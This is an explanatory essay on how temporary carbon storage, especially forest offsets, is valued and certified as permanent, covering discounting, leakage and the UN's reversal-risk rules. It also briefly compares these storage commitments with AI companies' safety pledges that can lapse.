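# Certifying Reversible Carbon Storage as Permanent, and Whether the Same Methods Could Cover AI Safety Commitments

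## What a carbon credit certifies and what an AI safety commitment promises

A carbon credit is a certificate for one tonne of carbon dioxide, or an equivalent amount of another greenhouse gas, that a project has removed from the atmosphere or kept out of it. Some companies buy credits to meet part of a legal obligation. California, for example, caps emissions from most of its economy and allows polluters to use credits for up to 6 percent of their obligation for emissions from 2026 through 2030. Other companies buy credits to meet their own climate targets. In both cases, the credit becomes an offset when the buyer counts it against its own emissions.

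A carbon credit's use depends on the stored carbon staying where it is. Carbon dioxide pumped deep into rock will probably stay there, but a forest can burn and release carbon that somebody has already paid to store. Carbon markets try to make the two kinds of storage interchangeable by holding some credits in reserve and checking the forests at intervals. Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) have made safety promises that can also be reversed, sometimes without anyone outside noticing. The question here is whether reserves and periodic checks could work for those promises too.

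### One credit, from forest to buyer

The Seattle timber company Green Diamond owns land in the Klamath Basin of southern Oregon that earlier owners logged heavily for decades. The company committed to a century of slower logging there, so that more trees would grow large and hold more carbon (Bernton, 2023, *A giant Oregon wildfire shows the limits of carbon offsets*). It enrolled the land in California's offset programme, which accepts forests across most of the United States. The larger of its two Klamath projects is called Klamath East.

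To issue a credit from such a project, surveyors first estimate how much carbon the trees hold. The owner then estimates the baseline, which is the carbon the land would have held without the project and so can't be surveyed. The California Air Resources Board, the state regulator, sets out the method in *California’s Compliance Offset Program* (2021). The owner works out how much logging the law and the timber market would allow, models forest growth under that logging for 100 years, and averages the carbon held over that period. The baseline may not fall below a minimum that depends partly on how much carbon similar forests in the region hold.

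Credits cover the difference between what the land holds and its baseline. If an acre holds 100 tonnes and its baseline is 70, the owner can claim 30, minus deductions for survey error and leakage. Leakage is logging that moves to other land when this land produces less timber.

Each credit combines a measured quantity with a hypothetical one, and the hypothetical one draws most of the criticism. Jim Hourdequin, who runs the timber company Lyme, told an audience at Yale in 2022 that many American forest projects had probably delivered little benefit. In his view, buyers often pay landowners to "not do what they were not going to do". Bernton describes a case in central Oregon, where the Confederated Tribes of Warm Springs earned credits on a roadless tract they had traditionally chosen not to log. The land qualified because the tribes had the legal right to log it. The regulator replies that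 its baselines are conservative and take account of legal and financial limits on logging. This dispute is about additionality, meaning whether the payment changed anything, and it would remain even if no credited tree ever burned.

Next, an independent firm verifies the survey and the baseline. Its work is then reviewed by the regulator and the registry, which records who holds each credit. The registry for Klamath East was ACR. It issues credits with serial numbers, which can then become California credits, according to its page *California Cap-and-Trade*. The serial numbers make it possible to trace each credit and to stop two buyers from using the same one. A buyer that uses a credit retires it, which takes it out of circulation.

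Klamath East received 1.14 million credits, according to *Think twice before resurrecting burned offset projects* (Badgley, 2024). Grayson Badgley is a forest ecologist at CarbonPlan, a non-profit that monitors the California programme. About 0.21 million of the credits went into the programme's buffer pool, a shared reserve against losses. The other 0.93 million could be sold and were worth about $14 million at average market prices. Microsoft bought some of Green Diamond's Klamath credits.

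California requires the owner to keep monitoring and to file annual reports for at least 100 years after the state issues a credit, and an independent verifier returns periodically. A buyer in 2020 was therefore relying on the conduct of a timber company and its successors, and on Oregon's climate, until 2120.

### What the fire undid

In July 2021 lightning started the Bootleg Fire, which burned more than 400,000 acres of southern Oregon, nearly 100,000 of them inside Klamath East. Green Diamond lost live trees holding about 3.3 million tonnes of carbon dioxide. The fire released only a small part of that. Most remains in dead trunks and will escape over decades as they fall and rot, or sooner if the land burns again.

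The trees had held almost three times as much carbon as the project had credits, because credits cover only the carbon above the baseline. Losses from a fire come out of that margin first. Badgley (2023), *Klamath East poised for automatic termination*, reports that the company's new figures put the carbon in living trees below the baseline, which left no carbon for the credits to represent. California's rules then required the project to end. The regulator approved the termination in March 2024 and cancelled 1.14 million credits from the buffer pool, while Green Diamond kept the money from its credit sales.

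A reversal is the loss of stored carbon after the regulator has issued credits for it. Suppose a buyer uses a credit for one tonne of carbon dioxide stored in a forest to offset one tonne of fossil emissions. If the forest burns, the stored tonne begins to enter the air too, "on top of the fossil emissions it was supposed to offset", as Badgley (2026) writes in *The 2026 fire season has officially begun for California forest offset projects*. Two more credited forests, one in Oregon and one in Washington State, were burning when that article appeared in July 2026.

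If the forest loses the stored carbon, the buyer cannot take back its own emissions, but the certificate stays the same and the buyer's accounts still balance. Unless someone measures the forest again and cancels other credits in place of the lost ones, no stored carbon supports the claim "we offset this tonne".

### A forest and deep rock compared

In geological storage, an industrial plant captures carbon dioxide from the open air or a chimney. Operators compress the gas and inject it into porous rock, usually about a kilometre down, beneath a layer of rock that gas cannot easily pass through. Some of the carbon dioxide dissolves in salty water between the grains, and some turns into solid mineral over time. The gas can leak, mainly through old wells and faults. Unlike a forest, though, the store is not exposed to drought, beetles or fire, and it contains no timber that someone could profit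 from cutting.

A forest holds its carbon only while the trees live and the owner leaves them standing. *California's forest carbon offsets buffer pool is severely undercapitalized* (2022) notes that California counts 100 years of storage as permanent, even though fossil carbon dioxide affects the atmosphere for hundreds to thousands of years.

Large buyers already grade the two kinds of storage differently. Microsoft's *Updating our Carbon Removal Portfolio* (2026) defines "high" durability as storage for thousands of years, and its main examples are geological storage and turning carbon dioxide into mineral. It grades forests "low" even where the contract runs for a century or more, citing "inherent reversal risks". The European Commission's voluntary certification framework also separates permanent removals from carbon farming, which covers forests and soils.

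Price helps explain why forest credits sell anyway. California credits, most of them from forests, averaged about $16 each in late 2021. Frontier, a group of companies that buys carbon removal jointly, expects capture from open air to cost $200 to $300 a tonne even at very large scale (*$915M in new funding to drive carbon removal's next phase of growth*, 2026). The supply of air-capture credits is also small. Canada's Deep Sky became the first North American company to deliver verified ones only in June 2026 (Stephenson, *Canadian company delivers North America’s first direct air capture carbon credits*, 2026). Microsoft, one of its customers, has a contract for 5,000 tonnes over ten years.

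### Compute, training runs and deployment

The AI commitments at issue concern two stages, training a model and deploying it. Both need compute, the computing power of specialised chips in data centres. During training, a developer adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, until the model performs well on large amounts of data. A training run can occupy many thousands of chips for weeks or months. Deployment begins when the developer releases the model to customers or starts using it inside the company.

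A compute pledge is a promise about how a company will use its computing power. The company might promise to reserve a share for safety research, as OpenAI did in 2023 with 20 percent of the compute it had secured by then, or to delay a training run until some condition is met. A deployment restriction is a promise not to release or use a model, or to do so only on stated terms, such as after certain tests or for vetted customers.

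Both kinds of promise differ from a carbon credit in ways that have nothing to do with permanence. A credit is issued for carbon that surveyors have already measured, while a pledge concerns what a company will do later. Credits are also counted in tonnes, so a tonne from Oregon can replace a tonne from Maine. Safety has no such unit, and nobody knows how much risk is removed when a safety researcher uses an hour of chip time. For most of these promises, the company also writes the terms, judges its own compliance and can change the text. No registry lists the promises or gives them serial numbers.

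A pledge, like a claim that a forest stores carbon, can stop being true after others have relied on it. A company may break its pledge outright, reinterpret the wording, publish a weaker version, or stop mentioning the subject. Each of these counts here as a lapse, the counterpart of a reversal in carbon storage.

### Two senses of "AI compute offset"

"AI compute offset" is not an established term, and a new reader would probably take it literally, as a carbon credit bought against the emissions of data centres. The market for those credits is large. Microsoft accounted for over three-quarters of disclosed contracted purchases in the carbon removal part of that market as of April 2026, according to data from CDR.fyi reported by ESG Dive.

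Microsoft's emissions rose 25 percent in its 2025 financial year, to 20.3 million tonnes. Its *2026 Environmental Sustainability Report* (2026) attributes the rise mainly to new data centres and to a decision to stop using certain renewable energy certificates. The total covers the whole company and its suppliers, so AI is responsible for only part of it. To offset its emissions, Microsoft signed contracts for about 78 million tonnes of removal between July 2023 and January 2026. The contracts are grouped below by how each project stores carbon.

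| Where the carbon goes | Microsoft's durability grade | Contracted tonnes | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forests | Low (generally under 100 years) | 40.7 million | 52% |
| Farm and pasture soil | Low (generally under 100 years) | 5.5 million | 7% |
| Biochar, a form of charcoal | Medium (hundreds of years to 1,000) | 1.6 million | 2% |
| Underground storage, mineral and weathered rock | High (thousands of years) | 30.4 million | 39% |

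Forests are the largest group, even though Microsoft's subtotals exclude a framework agreement for up to 18 million more tonnes from tree planting. Nearly all of the durable group comes from projects that capture or bury carbon from plant material. Air capture contributes less than a million tonnes.

These are contracts, and most of the credits do not exist yet. Microsoft often signs two to five years before a project starts storing carbon, some deliveries are spread over 30 years, and some projects fail to find finance. Microsoft can also change its mind about future purchases. In April 2026, Bloomberg's *Microsoft Staff Tell Carbon Removal Projects That Deals Paused* (2026) reported that employees had told some developers that purchases were on hold. Three days later, the company's sustainability chief said that the programme "has not ended" (Bloomberg, *Microsoft Rejects Speculation It's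 Axing Its Carbon Business*, 2026), and Microsoft soon made another purchase. Other AI companies buy on a smaller scale, including Google and Anthropic, which are among the companies behind Frontier's new $915 million commitment.

From here on, "AI compute offset" is used in its other sense, to mean a safety commitment presented as compensation for AI development. A company goes ahead with a more powerful model and justifies this by pointing to its safety research or to limits on the model's release. Companies do not usually call this an offset, but the structure is similar. The development happens now, and part of it is hard to undo. A developer can switch off a model that runs on its own servers, but it cannot recall weights that other people have downloaded, and rivals will still know what the model showed to be possible. The safety commitment has to hold for as long as the risk lasts.

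Three questions from the Klamath East case apply to both kinds of offset. The first is whether the two sides of the account are equivalent. A tonne stored in a tree is supposed to offset a tonne from a chimney, and safety research would likewise have to offset the added risk from a more dangerous model. The second is whether anyone can make good the loss if the compensating side fails, as California did by cancelling credits from other forests. The third is whether anyone will notice the failure. The Bootleg Fire sent smoke 30,000 feet into the air, but a company can move chips from one internal project to another without leaving any such sign.

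## Whether storage for a time can equal storage for good

Climate scientists mostly deny that a century of storage in a forest can cancel a fossil emission, which warms the planet for far longer. Some economists reply that it can cancel part of the emission, and they have a formula for how much. The two groups agree on most of the physics but disagree about whether equivalence requires the same temperature in every future year or the same total harm to people.

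### Why the warming lasts

Burning coal moves carbon into the air from rock that would otherwise have held it. Plants and seawater soon take up part of the gas, but Arcusa and Lackner (2025) point out in *Carbon sequestration ought to be permanent on climate-relevant timescales* that the natural carbon cycle takes tens of thousands of years to reabsorb it.

After carbon dioxide emissions stop, the surface temperature stays roughly constant for decades because two effects nearly cancel, as Allen, Frame and colleagues (2025) explain in *Geological Net Zero and the need for disaggregated accounting for carbon sinks*. The ocean and land keep absorbing carbon dioxide, which weakens its warming effect by about 0.3 percent a year. Meanwhile, the oceans are still slowly warming in response to past emissions, which pushes the surface temperature up at about the same rate. Warming therefore depends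 on the total carbon dioxide people have ever emitted, and hardly at all on when they emitted it.

A tonne of carbon dioxide from a chimney adds a small, nearly constant amount of warming, and a tonne stored in a forest subtracts the same amount while the forest stands. *The Social Value of Temporary Carbon Removals and Delayed Emissions* (Groom and Venmans, 2024) illustrates this with 256 combinations of climate models, in which a project removes a billion tonnes in 2020 and releases them in 2070. The removal makes the planet slightly cooler within about five years, and the difference stays roughly constant until the release. Soon afterwards, the temperature returns to what it would have been without the project.

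In 2071, though, the fossil emission that the project was supposed to offset will still be warming the planet. Matthew Brander, who studies carbon accounting at the University of Edinburgh, therefore argued in Mongabay's *Can impermanent carbon credits really offset forever emissions* (2023) that the storage must last as long as the emission does. Carbon Market Watch, a campaign group, puts the minimum at many thousands of years in *Mortgaging the atmosphere* (2023).

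Temporary storage has some lasting effect because parts of the climate respond slowly. Seas keep rising for centuries after the air has warmed, so a few cooler decades mean slightly less rise later. *Temporary carbon storage can mitigate slow-responding climate changes* (Dickau and Matthews, 2026) reports 48 simulations in which the world stores carbon until 2056 and releases all of it by 2100. About half of the peak benefit to sea level and ocean temperature remained in 2300, but that benefit was small. In the most favourable case, storage avoided about 4 percent of the change in those two measures by 2100 and 1.5 percent by 2300. Where emissions stayed high, almost no benefit remained by 2300. Permanent removal of the same carbon did better on nearly every measure. The simulations come from a single model with a simplified atmosphere, which matters more for the 2300 results than for the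 2100 results.

### Net zero with stores that leak

How much this matters for climate targets depends on how much the world relies on temporary storage. *Durability of carbon dioxide removal is critical for stabilizing temperatures* (Hausfather, 2024) describes how Cyril Brunner, Zeke Hausfather and Reto Knutti simulated different kinds of storage over about 500 years.

In the simplest test, the world emits a billion tonnes of carbon dioxide and removes a billion tonnes at the same moment. The test compares permanent storage with stores that hold carbon for an average of 1,000 years or 100 years. These stores leak a constant fraction of their contents each year, so the 100-year store loses 1 percent annually. Only permanent storage cancels the warming for the whole period. The climate does not cool by itself in the meantime, so carbon released after a century still does damage.

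The other test resembles an actual net-zero plan. The world cuts its emissions steeply but still emits 6 billion tonnes a year from activities that are hard to clean up, and it removes the same amount each year to compensate. With permanent storage, warming settles at around 1.8°C. With 100-year storage, it reaches about 2.6°C by 2500, although the accounts would show net zero every year.

A store that each year gains 6 billion tonnes and loses 1 percent of its contents can never hold more than 600 billion tonnes, because at that size it loses as much as it gains. Over four centuries, the projects would remove 2,400 billion tonnes from the air, but three-quarters of that would have returned by the end.

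The simulation assumes that nobody replaces the carbon that escapes. Replacing it would keep the temperature down, but the amount to replace each year would grow as the store grew. After 100 years the world would have to remove 12 billion tonnes a year, half of it to make up for leaks. After 400 years it would have to remove 30 billion tonnes a year, not far below the roughly 40 billion it emits today.

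Allen and 24 other climate scientists, several of whom wrote the 2009 papers behind the idea of net zero, derive a strict rule from the same physics. Under "geological net zero", anyone who still produces a tonne of carbon dioxide from fossil sources must permanently return a tonne to the solid Earth. The storage must be secure for centuries to millennia "without ongoing human intervention". A forest would fail that test even if its owners had looked after it for 500 years, because it would still need someone to look after it.

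Allen and colleagues give other reasons besides duration. Forests around the world are growing faster because the air contains more carbon dioxide, and governments count much of this growth as removal, entering more than 6.5 billion tonnes a year in their national accounts. But the calculation that temperatures level off at net zero already includes that uptake, so a country that also uses it to offset coal emissions counts it twice. Allen and colleagues also doubt that land and oceans can store much more carbon, since farming will keep producing emissions that the same land may have to absorb.

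Industry now stores about 0.1 percent as much carbon dioxide underground as fossil sources produce. The rule would require 100 percent, possibly by the middle of the century. Until then, the practical choice is often between temporary storage and no storage, so economists have tried to put a value on temporary storage.

### Tonne-years and rent

Early attempts to equate temporary and permanent storage used the tonne-year, which is one tonne of carbon dioxide kept out of the air for one year. The simplest version counts 100 tonne-years as one tonne stored permanently, so a project that stores a tonne for 50 years earns half a credit.

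Moura Costa and Wilson proposed a more generous version in 2000. Oceans and plants absorb part of any emission, so an emitted tonne accounts for only about 52 tonne-years in the air over its first century. The method divides years of storage by 52, so storing a tonne for 50 years earns more than 90 percent of a full credit, as Groom and Venmans note. A landowner who keeps the trees for about 52 years earns the full credit and may then cut them down.

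Fearnside and colleagues, also writing in 2000, started from the same curve and reached 42 percent. They treated the project as postponing an emission from year 0 to year 50. They counted carbon in the air only up to year 100, so the delay pushed part of the emission's time in the air past the cutoff. They credited that part as the benefit, even though the carbon would still be in the air in year 101.

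The results of all these methods depend mostly on the deadline. If permanence meant 1,000 years, simple division would credit a 50-year project with 5 percent of permanent storage. *Accounting for the climate benefit of temporary carbon storage in nature* reports factors ranging from about 30 to 130 tonne-years for each tonne emitted, and finds that the temperature benefit they imply bears almost no resemblance to the warming the storage actually avoids.

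Marland, Fruit and Sedjo suggested in 2001 that buyers rent storage for a fixed number of years. When the lease ends, the buyer is again responsible for the emissions and must renew, rent from someone else or pay for something permanent. Expiring credits work on the same principle. A lease covers only its own term, so it avoids the problem of equating temporary storage with permanent storage, but someone still has to decide what a year of storage is worth.

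### What a delay is worth

The rent should reflect the harm that the delay prevents. Suppose a tonne emitted today does $100 of harm, counting all future years in today's money. Economists call this figure the social cost of carbon. Suppose it rises by 2 percent a year, because a later emission affects a larger economy in a warmer world. Economists also count future harm for less than present harm, at a yearly rate called the discount rate, which we assume is 3 percent.

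Removing a tonne today and releasing it in 40 years has the same effect as preventing one emission now and causing another in 40 years. Preventing the first is worth $100. By year 40, the harm from a new emission has grown to about $223, which is worth $67 today when discounted at 3 percent a year. The storage is therefore worth $33, a third of the value of permanent storage.

Only the gap between the two rates affects this fraction. Write r for the discount rate, x for the growth in carbon damages and d for the difference, r − x. The release then costs e^(−dT) of the original benefit, where T is the number of years, and what remains is

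value of storage for T years, as a share of permanent storage = 1 − e^(−dT)

With d at 1 percent and T at 40, that is 33 percent.

Many stores have no end date but could fail in any year. Let h be the hazard rate, the chance per year that an intact store will be lost. The chance that it survives for t years is e^(−ht). A permanent store prevents some harm every year, and the share of its total value that arrives around year t is d·e^(−dt). A risky store delivers that share only if it is still intact, so the two terms multiply. Adding up all future years gives

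∫₀^∞ d·e^(−dt)·e^(−ht) dt = d / (d + h)

With d at 1 percent and h at 0.5 percent, the risky store is worth 67 percent of a permanent one. A store that faces this hazard and also ends after 40 years is worth 30 percent, by combining the two formulas:

d / (d + h) × (1 − e^(−(d + h)T))

This simplifies the method in Groom and Venmans (2023), *The social value of offsets*, which estimates that one tonne stored for 50 years is worth between 0.33 and 0.5 of a tonne stored permanently. An earlier draft, Groom and Venmans (2022), gave the rule of thumb that 2.5 tonnes stored for 50 years offset one tonne emitted. Under that rule, a project developer could sign a 50-year contract for 2.5 tonnes and owe nothing when it ended. LSE's *The social value of offsets* contrasts this with the usual practice of selling one forest tonne against one fossil tonne, which is in fact "an eternal contract".

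The estimate is sensitive to risk. In 2024 the same two economists used a higher hazard rate of 1.4 percent, at which half of all projects fail within 50 years, and found that a 50-year tonne was worth 31 percent of a permanent one. They also treated loss of additionality as a hazard, since a project stops adding anything once the forest would have grown back without it. Tropical forest credits with a poor record on both risks were worth only 14 percent even if the project had no end date, so a buyer would need at least seven tonnes to offset one. The formula also assumes a constant hazard, but the risk of fire may change as the climate warms.

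### How much depends on the discount rate

Both formulas fall to zero as d does. The table below shows how quickly.

| d (discount rate minus growth in damages) | 40 years | 100 years | 1,000 years | No end date, 0.5% hazard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 55% | 86% | 100% | 80% |
| 1% | 33% | 63% | 100% | 67% |
| 0.5% | 18% | 39% | 99% | 50% |
| 0.1% | 4% | 10% | 63% | 17% |
| Approaching 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

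Storing carbon for California's 100-year period is worth 63 percent as much as storing it permanently in the second row of the table and 10 percent as much in the fourth, and measuring trees cannot show which row is right.

Economists usually build the discount rate from two parts. One is pure time preference, which gives future people's wellbeing less weight simply because it lies in the future. The other reflects economic growth, because an extra dollar is worth less to later generations if they are richer. The 2022 draft used a discount rate of 3.2 percent and growth of 2 percent. Damages in its model grow with the economy and with temperature, so once temperatures level off, they grow only with the economy. That makes d about 1.2 percent and 40 years of storage worth 38 percent as much as permanent storage. Someone who thinks pure time preference should be one percentage point lower would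 get a d of 0.2 percent and value the same storage at 8 percent.

This is still disputed. Groom and Venmans cite a survey of economists in which the median answer for pure time preference was 0.5 percent and the most common answer was zero. They defend a positive discount rate overall, because a rate of zero would value a dollar equally whether it went to a rich generation or a poor one. That is a good argument against setting r at zero, but it has less force here because d can be close to zero even when r is well above zero.

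At exactly zero, the formula implies that permanent storage prevents an infinite amount of harm, so any storage that ends, even after 10,000 years, is worth nothing by comparison. Few scientists hold that view. Hausfather accepts storage of more than 1,000 years as permanent, which also sets a cutoff, though a much longer one than California's.

Britain and France derive their carbon prices from the cost of meeting a climate target. In the standard version of this method, the price rises at the discount rate, so carbon that a project stores and then releases before the target date earns no credit. The release makes the target exactly as much harder to reach as the storage made it easier. Groom and Venmans object that this ignores the harm people avoid while the carbon is stored. They argue that, by the same logic, nobody need worry about methane, which does most of its damage within a couple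 of decades.

### Who gets the benefit

Suppose a company emits one tonne of carbon dioxide and pays for three tonnes of 40-year storage, roughly what the formula requires when d is 1 percent. For 40 years, the air contains two tonnes less carbon dioxide than it would have with neither the emission nor the project. From year 41, it contains one tonne more for as long as fossil carbon lasts. The formula counts the cooler climate for the first two generations as equal to the warmer climate for everyone after them because it gives the later generations less weight.

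Brander and Broekhoff (2023), in *Methods that equate temporary carbon storage with permanent CO2 emission reductions*, agree that temporary storage has value because it can lower peak warming and buy time. But they object to carbon accounts that equate it with permanent reductions, because discounting produces false claims of net zero. They recommend that companies report emissions and removals without discounting. In a comment to the United Nations body then drafting rules for carbon credits, Broekhoff and others wrote that the Paris Agreement does not limit warming "only until the present value costs appear negligible".

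They are right about the accounts. The formula can show that a 40-year forest is worth its price, which a government with a limited budget needs to know. It cannot justify the claim "we offset this tonne" if readers take that to mean the tonne no longer warms the planet. The company in the example could say it had done as much good as harm, provided it also published its discount rate.

The conflict mostly disappears when the emission is short-lived too. Methane breaks down in the air within a couple of decades, so storing carbon for a few decades can cancel most of methane's warming as it occurs. Venmans, Rickels and Groom (2025), in *Temporary carbon dioxide removals to offset methane emissions*, calculate that storing about 87 tonnes of carbon dioxide for 30 years would offset one tonne of methane. Much less of the benefit moves between generations, so the result depends less on discounting.

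Climate scientists have reached a similar position. *Temporary carbon dioxide removal to offset short-lived climate forcers* (He, Riahi and colleagues, 2026) states that treating temporary removal as equivalent to permanent removal contradicts climate science, and proposes using temporary removal to offset short-lived gases. Hausfather would also let forests compensate for carbon that people release by clearing land. Neither use would cover a company's emissions from gas-fired power stations.

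### Whether renewal makes storage permanent

Groom and Venmans also make an argument that does not depend on the discount rate. If a new project begins whenever an old one ends, the chain of projects cools the planet exactly as much as a single permanent store. This is correct, and Allen's physics gives the same result. Storing carbon in a forest could therefore be as good as storing it in deep rock, for as long as somebody kept renewing the storage.

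The difficulty is the number of renewals, since 1,000 years takes 25 terms of 40 years. If each term has a 99 percent chance of running its course and passing safely to the next, the chance that all 25 succeed is 0.99 to the 25th power, or 78 percent. At 95 percent per term the chance falls to 28 percent, and at 90 percent it falls to 7 percent. For a 99 percent chance of lasting 1,000 years, each term would need a 99.96 percent chance of success. Carbon registries date only from the 1990s, so there is little evidence of how often 40-year terms succeed.

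The value formula makes the same chain look much safer. A 1 percent chance of failure in 40 years is a hazard rate of about 0.025 percent a year, and with d at 1 percent the chain is worth 98 percent of permanent storage. Both numbers are correct. At that d, only 5 percent of the value of a permanent store arrives after year 300, so a failure in year 700 hardly lowers the calculated value, though it would presumably matter more to the people alive then.

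It also matters whether chains fail separately or together. If thousands of forests each have a 22 percent chance of failing at some point, and they fail independently, about 22 percent of the carbon will be lost over the millennium. Storing about 1.3 tonnes for every tonne emitted, or holding a reserve, could cover that loss. But if one institution renews all the contracts, its collapse would leave every forest unprotected at once. The average loss is the same in both cases, but extra tonnes help only when the forests fail independently.

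*The Value of Reversible Carbon Storage in a Zero-Emissions World* (Mayer, Dumortier and colleagues, 2026) models a large renewal scheme. American farmers receive ten-year contracts to grow cover crops, which add carbon to the soil, on up to 22.75 million hectares at a time. When a farmer leaves, the scheme enrols new land as a replacement until none is left. Land that has lost its carbon cannot be enrolled again. The results below are in millionths of a degree because the cooling is tiny.

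| Share of contracts renewed | Cooling in 2050 | Cooling in 2100 | Cooling in 2500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 141 | 195 | 228 |
| 50% | 141 | 178 | 5 |
| 0% | 141 | 22 | 2 |

In 2050 the three schemes look identical. Even in 2100 the scheme that loses half its farmers every ten years has delivered nine-tenths as much cooling as the perfect one, because new land has made up for most of the losses. Once the new land runs out, the cooling fades to almost nothing. An inspector who looked only at the total in 2100 could easily conclude that the scheme was working.

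Mayer and colleagues also estimated the cost of an alternative to renewing farm contracts forever. Farmers store the carbon for the first few decades, and as it escapes, machines capture an equal amount from the air and put it underground. Over the period to 2500, this costs $0.2 billion to $0.8 billion per millionth of a degree, compared with $0.3 billion to $1.3 billion for renewing the contracts forever and $1.4 billion to $2.2 billion for buying underground storage from the start.

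The cheapest plan therefore renews temporary storage for only a few decades, then replaces it with permanent storage. This requires somebody to pay for the permanent storage, and air capture to be much cheaper by then. The price of air capture is supposed to fall as companies build more plants, but they may not build them if cheap farm contracts take the early customers. The model assumes both the payment and the falling price, and Mayer and colleagues warn that nobody can guarantee the commitments behind the plan.

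## How permanent and temporary storage are certified differently

Replacing carbon storage on farms with underground storage after a few decades works only if the carbon stays underground. Nobody can monitor a storage site for thousands of years before certifying it, so a regulator that calls geological storage permanent is relying on a forecast that very little gas will escape, and on a company or government that must act if the forecast is wrong.

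### How much gas escapes from deep rock

Leakage here means gas escaping from the store, not the displaced logging that forest accountants call by the same name. The longest record comes from Sleipner, a gas field off Norway, where the operator has injected up to a million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year since 1996 without detecting a leak. Thirty years of data provide little evidence about leakage over the next 10,000 years, so long-term estimates come from models and expert judgement. In 2005 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change judged that well-chosen, well-run sites would very likely keep more than 99 percent of their gas for 100 years, and would likely keep as much for 1,000.

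*Estimating geological CO2 storage security to deliver on climate mitigation* (Juan Alcalde and colleagues, 2018) models storage over 10,000 years. In the model, some gas escapes to the surface while the rest gradually becomes immobile as it dissolves in water or gets stuck in the pores of the rock. For a well-regulated region with a moderate number of wells, there was a 50 percent chance that leakage would stay below 0.0008 percent a year. More than 98 percent of the gas was still underground after 10,000 years. The 100-year stores in Hausfather's net-zero simulation lose carbon more than a thousand times faster.

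In the model, poorly regulated storage kept only about 78 percent of the gas for 10,000 years. That is still far better than a forest, but the forecast depends partly on people finding and sealing old wells and choosing suitable rock. *A prudent planetary limit for geologic carbon storage* (2025), by Matthew Gidden and colleagues, shows how much the choice of rock matters. Excluding places where storage could endanger people or the environment, for example through earthquakes, cut the estimate of the world's usable capacity from nearly 12,000 billion tonnes to about 1,460 billion.

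The food company Archer Daniels Midland (ADM) stores carbon dioxide from its ethanol plant underground at Decatur, Illinois. In 2024 it found corrosion in one of the deep monitoring wells meant to keep the store safe. About 8,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide and salty water had leaked through the well into rock above the approved storage zone. The US Environmental Protection Agency found that ADM had violated its permit. ADM paused injection that autumn, after signs of a problem in a second monitoring well.

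The agency reported no threat to drinking water, and the fluid stayed deep underground. None of the stored carbon dioxide is known to have reached the air, so a carbon accountant would have recorded no reversal. The leak still counts against the forecast, because gas left the zone that the permit relied on through a well the operator had drilled. The leak did not become public until months after ADM had found the corrosion.

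### Who answers for a leak

The European Union's 2009 directive on geological storage names a responsible party for every stage. An operator must provide financial security before injecting carbon dioxide. If the gas escapes, the operator has to repair the site and surrender one emission allowance, a permit from the EU's carbon market, for each tonne that reaches the air. A leaked tonne therefore costs the operator as much as a tonne emitted from a chimney.

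The operator remains responsible for the site after closing it, normally for at least 20 years. The state then takes over responsibility if the available evidence indicates that the gas will stay "completely and permanently contained". The operator must show that the gas has behaved as its models predicted, that there is no detectable leak, and that the site is becoming more stable. It must also seal the site and pay in advance for at least 30 years of monitoring. After the transfer, the state may monitor less, and it can recover further costs only if the operator was at fault, for example because it hid data.

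The transfer creates some moral hazard, since a company that knows its liability will end has less reason to care what happens to the site in 200 years. Leaving the liability with the company permanently would probably be worse, because few companies last for centuries and a bankrupt company can't cover the damage. No commercial-scale site in the EU has yet completed the transfer, so regulators have not had to decide how much evidence is enough to approve one.

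A forest owner in California has to monitor the trees for 100 years after the last credit is issued, while the operator of a permanent carbon store in Europe may hand the site over to the government after 20 years. The operator's duty is shorter because regulators expect less to go wrong with permanent storage, and because the government has agreed to take on the remaining risk.

### Negligible risk in the UN carbon market

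The Paris Agreement Crediting Mechanism (PACM) is the carbon market that the United Nations is setting up. A Supervisory Body under the UN climate convention (UNFCCC) makes its rules. The UNFCCC standard *Addressing non-permanence and reversals in mechanism methodologies*, in force since October 2025, treats deep rock, forests, biochar and concrete alike as stores that could lose carbon, rather than first sorting them into permanent and temporary. Any of them can in principle qualify as having a negligible risk of reversal.

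The standard defines risk as negligible if the expected loss over 100 years is no more than a set percentage of all the credits a project has received. The 100 years start no earlier than the end of the period in which the project earns credits. The stored carbon must also have reached a steady state, or be stable for at least 100 years from the date of the demonstration.

Suppose a store loses a constant fraction h of its carbon each year. After 100 years it has lost a fraction 1 − e^(−100h) of its original carbon, so a limit of p on the total loss allows a yearly loss of at most −ln(1 − p)/100. The table applies this formula to four possible limits.

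| Limit on credits lost in 100 years | Highest yearly loss that passes |
|---|---|
| 1% | 0.010% |
| 5% | 0.051% |
| 10% | 0.105% |
| 20% | 0.223% |

At Alcalde's loss rate of 0.0008 percent a year, a geological store would lose about 0.08 percent in a century and pass easily. A group of forests with an annual hazard rate of 0.5 percent would lose 39 percent over a century and fail the loosest limit in the table. At the 1.4 percent rate that Groom and Venmans used in 2024, the loss would be 75 percent.

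A forest's percentage loss can also be ambiguous if its credits cover only part of its carbon. Suppose a forest holds 300 tonnes when crediting ends, of which 100 have earned credits. The rules measure later losses from that 300-tonne level, so losing 3 tonnes means losing 1 percent of the forest's carbon but 3 percent of its credits. UNFCCC's *Reversal risk assessment* (2026), a set of slides from the June meeting of the market's expert panel, tells the panel to specify which percentage each equation uses.

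A favourable average is not enough to pass. UNFCCC's *Elements related to non-permanence and reversals for inclusion in relevant regulatory documents* lists the evidence that a project must submit:

- Modelling, or another suitable method, has to cover every risk that exists or that current science can reasonably foresee, including risks that arise after monitoring stops.
- Assumptions have to become more cautious as uncertainty grows, whether the uncertainty lies in the measurements, the model or the expected course of events.
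- The project must use the unfavourable end of a 95 percent confidence interval.
- A sensitivity analysis, which tests how the result changes under different assumptions, has to confirm the finding. If it does not, the risk is not negligible.

The confidence bound could exclude projects whose central estimates are within the limit. A site with an estimated loss of 0.3 percent but an upper bound of 4 percent fails a 1 percent limit. Alcalde's figure of 0.0008 percent is a median, with an even chance that the true rate is higher, so an operator could not simply quote it. More measurements would help by narrowing the interval, even if the central estimate stayed the same.

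For a forest, the hardest part may be predicting what people will do. The panel's draft tool for scoring projects, UNFCCC's *Reversal Risk Assessment*, uses satellite records and climate models to estimate the risk of fire, drought and insects. The panel found no studies that gave it a clear basis for projecting losses that people cause, and it asked the public for suggestions. A forest owner seeking negligible-risk status would need to forecast a century of timber prices, land sales and changes in the law. People can also damage a geological store, for instance by drilling into it, but they have less to gain from doing so.

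If the Supervisory Body accepts the evidence, the project can stop monitoring. The mechanism's registry rules also provide for a tag on credits with negligible risk. A forest credit and a deep-rock credit could then carry the same tag, which is how the market could treat a reversible store like a permanent one.

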